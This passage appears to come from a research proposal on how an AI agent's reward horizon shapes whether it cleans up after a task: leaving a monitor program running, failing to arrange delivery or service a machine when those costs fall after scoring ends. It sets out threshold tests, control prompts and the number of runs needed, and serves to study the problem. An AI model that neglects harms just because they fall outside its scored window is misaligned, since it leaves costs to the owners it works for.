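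| Last step that counts | Delivery | Monitor | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not arranged | Left running | Not serviced |
| 12 | Arranged | Either choice scores the same | Not serviced |
| 13 | Arranged | Stopped | Not serviced |
| 15 | Arranged | Stopped | Serviced |

Testing for thresholds is more informative than simply comparing short and long horizons. More penalties during training might make a copy more careful in general, but that would give it no particular reason to service the machine only when scoring extended to step 15. If each kind of clean-up appeared at its own threshold, the scoring horizon would be the likely cause.

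The copies would all need the same information. Otherwise, a copy scored to step 15 could learn from its penalties that machines break down, while one scored to step 10 could not. Every prompt should therefore list the later harms and when they occur, but not the scoring horizon, which each copy would have to learn from its rewards. The simulation could calculate the later harms immediately, so that every copy received its total score after the same amount of work.

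Researchers could then test the other explanations separately. They could explicitly tell one more group of copies to stop every program they start and keep every promise, and remove the list of later costs from another group's prompt. If even copies scored only to step 10 cleaned up when told to, clearer requests would be a simple remedy. If copies scored to step 15 neglected the machine because the list was missing, agents would need better information as well as a longer horizon.

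Each condition would need several separately trained copies, because two copies can turn out differently by chance. To distinguish reliably between clean-up rates of 40% and 60%, for example, researchers would also need about 100 independent runs in each condition. LegacyWorld's 28 runs per model would be too few.

Researchers could run a simpler version in an afternoon by skipping the training and telling an existing model when its score stops counting. Two prompts could list the same costs up to step 30, with one saying that the score covers costs to step 10 and the other to step 15. The result would be harder to interpret, because a model might service the machine in the second case either to raise its score or because it takes the later cutoff as a hint that the owner cares about the machine. Changing the reward during training, without changing the prompt, avoids giving the model that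 hint.
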